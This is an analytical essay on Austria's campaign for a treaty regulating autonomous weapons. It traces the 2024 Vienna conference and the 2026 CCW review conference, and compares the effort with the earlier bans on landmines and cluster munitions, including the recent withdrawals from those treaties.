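On 29 and 30 April 2024 Austria hosted a conference in Vienna called "Humanity at the Crossroads". More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states, UN and Red Cross officials, campaigners, academics and people from technology companies. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone had organised regional conferences.

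Delegates discussed draft treaties at the Vienna meetings on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2007. The 2024 meeting instead consisted of speeches and panels, and ended with a summary by the chair, Austria's foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg. He found a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach. The summary recorded the host's judgement of the debate and did not commit states to anything, whereas the states that endorsed the Oslo Declaration in 2007 had promised to conclude a treaty by a set date. Austria sent the summary to the UN Secretary-General as material for the report that resolution 78/241 had requested.

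Some participants hoped for negotiations outside the CCW. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for a treaty, called the CCW "a dead end" and wanted negotiations in the General Assembly. Klare judged that most participants leaned towards this view and listed Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan and South Africa among the states that echoed Aguirre. Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey and the United States preferred to keep the talks in the CCW.

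This probably overstates how much states wanted to leave the CCW, because those on the first list had declared support for negotiating a treaty, which they could also do inside the CCW. Austria's later conduct fits that reading. In its 2024 submission to the Secretary-General, Austria praised the CCW's work, asked for a treaty by 2026 and did not say where states should negotiate it. Two years later Kmentt still hoped that the text before the CCW's expert group would be "the basis for future negotiations". He named the CCW's review conference in November 2026 as the time for a common decision. The Vienna conference built support for a treaty, but Austria did not use it to start a stand-alone process.

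### The rules Austria wants

In that submission, Austria objected to the word "lethal" in the CCW's term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death.

Austria would ban any system whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. It would also ban any system that selects and attacks people in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or "the dictates of public conscience". This second ban could cover every weapon that selects human targets by itself, or only some of them, depending on what one thinks dignity requires.

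Under the submission, all other autonomous weapons would remain legal if people kept meaningful control over them. Such control requires the user to understand how the weapon functions and to assess the setting in which it will operate. These two requirements lead to limits on how long the weapon may run, over what area, how many times it may attack and what types of target it may select. The operator must also be able to judge the foreseeable effects of an attack in legal and moral terms.

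A ship's defence system that fires on incoming missiles would probably be permitted if its crew switched it on for a short time, in waters they knew to be clear of civilian traffic, and allowed it to engage only missiles. A drone that searched a city for several days and chose human targets using software whose behaviour its operators could not predict would fall under the first ban, and very likely under the second.

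Humans can also lose control of a weapon after it has entered service, for instance when machine learning changes how it behaves. Austria therefore wants states to reassess each system, including the data it depends on, whenever its functioning changes. It also asks for safeguards against biased data, cyberattacks and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Those who authorise an attack would remain accountable for it, so they must be able to explain and predict what the weapon will do. Regular international reviews would cover how states carried out these rules.

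Austria wants the law to apply beyond the battlefield, since police forces and armed groups may use autonomous weapons too. A CCW protocol would be poorly suited to that, because the convention deals with armed conflict.

### The seven-state proposal

The expert group was due to finish its work in September 2026. On the last day, Le Poidevin reported that resistance from the United States and Russia had put an agreement in doubt (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The group did agree on a weakened set of elements for a possible instrument. Later that month, Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called for clear international rules in her speech at the United Nations (Heute, *Meinl-Reisinger warnt bei UN vor "Terminator"-Szenario*, 2026).

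In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol. The details come from *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) by Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an organisation that advocates a treaty. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), confirms the seven countries and their aim of starting negotiations.

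Under the proposal, an expert group open to all members would negotiate in Geneva for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, and would have to submit a draft protocol to the CCW's annual meeting that year. The seven states wanted to fix the timetable and the form of the result. For the content, their proposal referred to the elements agreed in September, which Russia and the United States had helped to shape. It contained no prohibitions of its own, unlike Austria's draft of November 1996, which already included a complete ban.

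Austria's choice of partners is one of the clearer links to its earlier work. Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had been in the cluster munitions core group with Austria, and Belgium had been in the landmine core group. All of the seven except Panama had submitted the 2023 resolution together. Kmentt also links Austria's work on nuclear weapons to its work on autonomous ones.

Other similarities are weaker evidence that Austria was following its earlier method. It again hosted a large conference in Vienna, worked closely with the Red Cross and invited campaigners, but a government might do all of this for any disarmament cause. Austria did not mention the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions in its 2024 submission, nor did Kmentt in his 2026 speech. The seven states also asked for a protocol inside the CCW, whereas the Ottawa and Oslo Processes had moved negotiations outside it.

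Peru, another former member of the cluster munitions core group, provided the chair of the committee that would handle the issue at the review conference. On 23 October its ambassador, Elmer Schialer, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in 2027, 15 in 2028, and a draft protocol by the end. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both this plan and the First Committee's vote six days later. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against. Russia and the United States had earlier said they preferred discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol.

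The resolution that received 163 votes in favour asked for negotiations on "an instrument", a word that also covers political declarations, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for a binding treaty. Fewer states backed binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the review conference. Farge (2026) reported about 100 for Reuters in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*. Løvold says 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty, but that figure is not limited to positions taken at the conference. Even the lowest count is a large majority of the CCW's 128 members, if most of those states belong to it.

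### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia's objection to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. According to Løvold, the central sentence changed as follows:

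| Time | Proposed task |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with the main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording; "consider and formulate" offered in place of "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument presumed to be a protocol; then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
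| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

News agencies confirm how this sequence ended, but not every step. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Farge also reported hours of argument over a few words, and an agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding.

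Løvold writes that Russia refused the 2 a.m. text, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the headline of his article blames Russia and the United States equally. Delegates told each other that the head of the Russian delegation lacked instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Farge also attributes the weakening of the text to Russia's opposition, while naming the United States and Israel among the countries that opposed binding rules. It seems that the United States helped weaken the text and Russia forced the final changes.

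The result gives the CCW two more years of work, until 2028. The members may still produce a binding protocol, but they have not promised to, and any one of them can block it. The new mandate lacks the word "negotiate", which appeared even in the vague mandate on cluster munitions that the CCW adopted in November 2007. An end date survived from the seven states' plan, but it is a year later than they had wanted.

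Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement, as did the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, though she conceded that it might fall short. Thöni expects the coming work to determine which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. That is close to the two-tier structure Austria favours, but without the commitment to make it binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Farge that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

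### Austria's reaction

Meinl-Reisinger also called the result disappointing and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem, as Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026) reported on 22 November. She said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position and would keep working to regulate these weapons. She did not announce a process outside the CCW.

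On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of the Austrian Parliament voted unanimously for a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), the resolution asks the government to keep pursuing a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over target selection and the use of force. It also asks for international rules on all other autonomous weapons and a common position among EU states. The government is to pursue these aims multilaterally, above all through the United Nations, which leaves the choice of forum open. An all-party motion of April 2024 had made a similar request.

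Austria legislated at home before the final negotiations on both landmines and cluster munitions, but it has not done so for autonomous weapons. The Greens wanted a national ban on fully autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and attack people on their own. David Stögmüller, one of their members of parliament, argued that Austria needed such a law to be credible abroad. The government had given much the same reason for its cluster munitions moratorium in 2007. Gudrun Kugler of the conservative People's Party, which is part of the governing coalition, said that the parties agreed on the main demands but that there were concerns about Austria acting alone. The coalition's resolution left the law out. Stögmüller said that, as far as he could tell, the resistance came from a single section of the defence ministry.

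## Whether the method suits autonomous weapons

### From objects to software

Landmines and cluster munitions are physical objects that inspectors can check against a definition and count, and that contractors can then dismantle. Autonomy, by contrast, is a capability that an army can often add to weapons it already owns by changing their software.

| Aspect | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapon systems |
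| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the definition depends on | How the mine goes off | Number, weight and features of submunitions | Who or what selects the target |
| Whether outsiders can recognise the weapon | Yes, from the mine | Yes, from the shell or its debris | Often not, since identical hardware can run different software |
| How a state gets rid of it | Destroys its stock | Destroys its stock | Removes software, which it could reinstall |
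| Evidence of civilian harm when talks began | Extensive | Extensive | Thin |
| Military value when talks began | Low for many armies, high for some | Disputed | High and rising |

The Turkish company STM sells a small quadcopter, the Kargu-2, that carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target. STM has advertised one mode in which an operator steers the drone by video and another in which the drone recognises a target in its camera image and attacks by itself. Few armies would accept an outright ban on the Kargu-2, because it would also take away an ordinary remote-controlled weapon. Negotiators would therefore have to ban or limit the autonomous mode.

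They would then have to define when a person has chosen the target. A person has chosen it if the operator marks a truck on the screen and the drone keeps following that truck after jamming cuts the radio link. If the operator instead marks out four square kilometres and sets the drone to attack any military truck it finds there within an hour, the software selects the target. A drone that loses the marked truck behind a building and starts following a similar one on the other side falls somewhere in between. Trucks also have drivers, so a ban on attacking people would need a rule for occupied vehicles.

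Negotiators would also have to choose between banning possession and banning use. If armies could keep the drone but not use its autonomous mode, they would have nothing to destroy, and a government could break the rule within minutes of deciding to. Proving a violation would be hard, because the wreckage looks the same in either mode. Researchers could study the M85 in Lebanon from its debris, but only electronic logs would show whether a person or the software chose the drone's target, and the army that launched it would hold those logs. A useful treaty would probably have to require armies to keep the logs and give outsiders some way to see them.

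Governments dealt with a similar difficulty in 1995, when the members of the CCW prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, while armies went on using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Elizabeth Minor works for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. Minor (2024) argued in *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation* that states already broadly share an understanding of what autonomous weapons are, and agree on combining prohibitions with positive obligations. States may share the general idea, but the Kargu-2 shows that it leaves many details unsettled.

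Minor also wanted a specific ban on systems that target people, and *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, calls for one too. Such a ban would be easier to define than a general limit on autonomy, although the definition would have to settle whether targeting an occupied vehicle counts as targeting people.

Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a European company that makes military AI, doubts that autonomous weapons are new. At a 2025 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he cited a 1980s anti-tank mine as an example of autonomy that armies already had. His example is accurate but does little for his case, because anti-personnel mines also go off without a soldier choosing the victim, and most countries have banned them.

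The cluster munitions convention is a more awkward precedent for Austria. It permits some munitions only if each submunition can detect and attack a single target, so a sensor rather than a soldier selects the target. In 2008 the negotiators regarded that ability as a safeguard for civilians. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether it still is one. Under Austria's proposals, such munitions could probably remain legal if the user limited where and when they searched for targets.

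### Evidence of harm

Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could bring survivors to the negotiations, and clearance teams could show delegates what they had dug up. The best-known reported use of an autonomous weapon comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Kargu-2 drones and other weapons in 2020 against retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that the Kargu-2's autonomous mode had killed anyone, and the people under attack were fighters, not civilians. The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button.

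Other reports concern related technology. Minor cited Israel's use of AI systems to suggest targets in Gaza as a warning of what happens when speed erodes human control. But people still approve those strikes, so the systems are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. In Ukraine, UN monitors have recorded many civilian casualties from short-range drones, but pilots steer most of these drones by video.

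There is therefore little solid evidence that autonomous targeting has harmed civilians. This only weakly suggests that such harm is rare, because it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a drone was in autonomous mode.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer made the best-known case against copying the earlier campaigns. They compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded that campaigners had modelled their strategy on past successes instead of fitting it to the new problem. Autonomy is harder to picture and to ban than the weapons the earlier campaigns stigmatised, because it is a function that many weapons can have rather than a recognisable category of weapon.

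Rosert and Sauer also doubted the argument that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. This argument depends on the state of the technology, and better software could weaken it. They recommended relying more on arguments about human dignity, and calling for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control instead of only a ban on a category of weapons.

Treaties do not always need a long record of victims. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely. The campaign for the nuclear weapons ban relied heavily on studies of what a future explosion would do, although it could also point to survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear testing. However, no nuclear-armed state has joined that ban, so it is not a very encouraging precedent.

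Austria and the campaigners now do much of what Rosert and Sauer recommended. Austria's 2024 submission combined bans with a duty of meaningful human control and emphasized dignity. At the 2025 panel, Austria's ambassador Stefan Pehringer argued that machines making life-and-death decisions contradict human dignity. Gerald Folkvord of Amnesty International Norway agreed and asked who could be held responsible if such a machine killed someone unlawfully.

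The dignity argument does not depend on whether machines make more mistakes than soldiers. Tallis argued that combining data from many sensors can make attacks more precise. If he is right, a treaty based on casualty figures might favour some autonomous weapons, while one based on dignity could still ban those that target people. But governments that expect autonomous weapons to save their own soldiers' lives may find the dignity argument less persuasive than photographs of injured children.

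### What the treaties did without the major powers

The United States, Russia and China have joined neither earlier treaty. The Mine Ban Treaty now has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Human Rights Watch counts 124 countries in the cluster munitions convention, probably including about a dozen that have signed but not ratified it.

The mine treaty has had a visible effect on its members. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the campaigners' latest annual survey, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines and cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the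 Mines report out now* (2026). The cleared area is small compared with the roughly 132,000 square kilometres of Ukraine that may be contaminated, though surveys will probably find much of that land safe. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that millions of mines remain in national stockpiles.

| Measure, 2025 | Mines and unexploded ordnance | Cluster munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
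| People killed or injured | At least 6,929, the most since 2020 | At least 1,063, the third-highest total since 2010 |
| Civilian share | 84% | 87% |
| States reported as recent users | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Users that belong to the relevant treaty | Ukraine | None |

The figures for cluster munitions come from B.T.'s *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). The figures for mines include casualties from other explosive remnants of war, so they do not measure the effect of the mine ban directly. Just over half of those casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the mine ban treaty.

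Austria's *Universalization* (2025), a statement to the treaty's members, says that the ban's influence reaches far beyond them and mentions several non-members that have stopped producing, using or transferring mines. Global Rift notes that the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using mines for years. Some governments joined later, including Turkey, which only observed the Vienna meeting in 1997 but joined in 2003.

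It is hard to know how much of this restraint the treaty caused, since many of these states were not fighting the kind of war in which armies lay large minefields. Russia's use of mines in Ukraine suggests that the stigma does little to restrain a non-member once it is fighting such a war.

This matters more for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Many heavily mined countries wanted the 1997 treaty, and they could clear their land and care for survivors without help from the United States or Russia. There is no comparable stock of old autonomous weapons to clear, so most of a treaty's benefit would have to come from changing what armies buy and how they fight. It might still restrain the many states that will buy such weapons instead of developing them. At the 2025 panel Peixi Xu, a Chinese academic who was not speaking for his government, said that China was ready to accept binding prohibitions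 if powers such as Britain, Russia and the United States accepted total bans. No group of willing states can meet that condition by itself.

### The withdrawals

No state had left either treaty until Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention on 6 March 2025. Its government had argued that Russia used the weapon and that Lithuania needed it for defence. Five states then withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, and the United Nations' *Chapter XXVI* records the dates.

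| State | Notice given | Withdrawal effective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia and cited the regional security situation. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsakhkna, said that "we must not impose unilateral restrictions on armaments that the adversary does not observe", as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia notifies UN of withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). His argument would apply equally to a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia had not joined.

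Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. Instead, it told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The UN notice *Ukraine* (2025) gives the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as the legal basis. Ukraine's foreign ministry said that the country had faithfully kept its obligations, while Russia's mass use of mines since 2022 had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor" (Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*).

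Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that Article 62, the provision on fundamental changes of circumstances that Ukraine relied on, does not apply to armed conflict. Switzerland also rejected the suspension, noting that even a withdrawal cannot take effect until the fighting ends (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, 2025). The treaty's drafters had foreseen that a state at war might want to use mines again, so it is difficult to argue that war itself releases a member.

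Austria responded more firmly to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty than to the five withdrawals. In its December 2025 statement to the treaty's members, it acknowledged the security situation of the five departing states, regretted their decision and hoped they would again promise never to use mines. It could do little more, since the treaty allows withdrawal. It supported Ukraine's self-defence but said that the treaty "does not permit suspension" and warned against setting a precedent for other humanitarian treaties.

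Austria also filed a formal objection with the UN Secretary-General, as did Belgium, Colombia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. According to *States Parties Affirm*, by Norwegian People's Aid, the members then agreed in their final report that the treaty does not allow suspension. But researchers for the campaigners' 2026 survey found that Ukraine had been using mines at the front.

Six of about 166 states is a small share, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since the start of 2025. But these six had the strongest military reasons to want mines, and their commitment to the ban did not last. A treaty on autonomous weapons may face similar military pressure from the start. Armies facing Russia want drones that keep working under jamming, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, who opened the 2025 panel, pointed out that defenders need computers to respond to very fast or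 very large attacks.

Austria's two-tier approach partly meets this concern because it would leave many defensive systems legal. Front-line states would find it harder to accept a ban on weapons that target people, particularly if Russia used such weapons against their infantry.

### Whether neutrality makes bans cheap for Austria

Austria has no border with Russia and no allies to defend, so one could easily suspect it of promoting bans that will weaken other countries' militaries rather than its own. Its army lost little capability when it banned landmines, but it later gave up usable cluster munitions.

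In his personal essay *Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation*, Kmentt (2024) acknowledges that Austria is often accused of free-riding on other countries' security. He replies that disarmament is a security policy that serves Austria's interests and should not be mistaken for pacifism. In his view, a small state benefits from strong international law, and Austria can contribute to Europe's security by preventing conflicts and mediating as well as by strengthening its army. But he adds that such a contribution has to be credible, and notes that the foreign ministry had not received a budget increase like the defence ministry's.

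This answers the general charge of free-riding better than the specific one about weapons. Kmentt writes that neutrality gives Austria more room to promote new law than NATO members have, because they must coordinate their positions with others, especially the United States. That neutrality is also why critics discount Austria's bold positions. On the merits, he argues that the military usefulness of mines seems slight compared with the long-term suffering they cause, though Poland and Finland evidently weigh the two differently.

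Some NATO members share Austria's view, which weakens the objection. Norway belongs to NATO and borders Russia, yet it has stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty and formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of it. Austria has fewer NATO partners on autonomous weapons. Of the seven states that proposed negotiations in October 2026, only Belgium is a member. Winning over a few more members, preferably near Russia, would answer the objection better than anything Austria could say about its motives.

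### Three routes to a treaty

Supporters of a treaty can continue in the CCW, ask the General Assembly to convene negotiations, or organise a stand-alone process.

| Route | Who can block | Who would probably join | How fast it can move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCW | Any one of its 128 members | Perhaps some major military powers, if they had agreed to the text | Talks run until 2028, with no duty to produce a treaty |
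| General Assembly | No single state, if the rules allow votes | A broad group, though probably not the major powers | Less than four months from first session to adoption for the nuclear weapons ban in 2017 |
| Stand-alone process | No single state, if the participants choose voting rules | Mainly states that already want a treaty | 14 months from Canada's appeal to signature for mines; 21 months from the Oslo Declaration for cluster munitions |

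The United States, Russia, India and several American allies have defended the CCW as the proper forum. Its supporters argue that it includes the states with the most advanced weapons and balances humanitarian concerns against military needs. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for mines, because rules on autonomous weapons depend so heavily on what the leading developers do. But those developers can take part without accepting limits, and in November 2026 their participation led to a mandate that did not include the word "negotiate".

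*An Agenda for Action* (2022), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concluded that a stand-alone process or one begun by the General Assembly could produce a strong treaty. Drawing on the earlier bans, it recommended that participants share a common purpose, decide by vote if necessary, set ambitious deadlines and include a wide range of states and organisations. Minor likewise asked for a forum in which "a highly militarised minority" could not block progress. Folkvord said that the landmine talks had made real progress only once people from affected regions joined them.

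One advantage of the General Assembly over a stand-alone process is that every UN member can take part without first accepting the goal of a ban. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote after a few states have blocked consensus on it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. A few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. A similar vote might work for autonomous weapons if the CCW produced a good draft that only a few members refused to accept. It would be less useful if those members had already weakened the draft during the search for consensus.

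A stand-alone process would give its supporters the most control over the text, since they could limit voting to states that accept its aim, as supporters of the mine ban did in Oslo in 1997. Kmentt writes that humanitarian disarmament puts a strong, clear norm ahead of a weaker one with more members. That choice is riskier for autonomous weapons, because a strong treaty without the main developers might have little effect on the weapons they build.

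Supporters of a treaty could start a stand-alone process before the CCW's mandate runs out in 2028. The Oslo Process ran alongside the CCW's talks on cluster munitions and put pressure on them. If willing states began such a process early in 2027 and moved as fast as the Ottawa Process did, they could sign a treaty in the spring of 2028.
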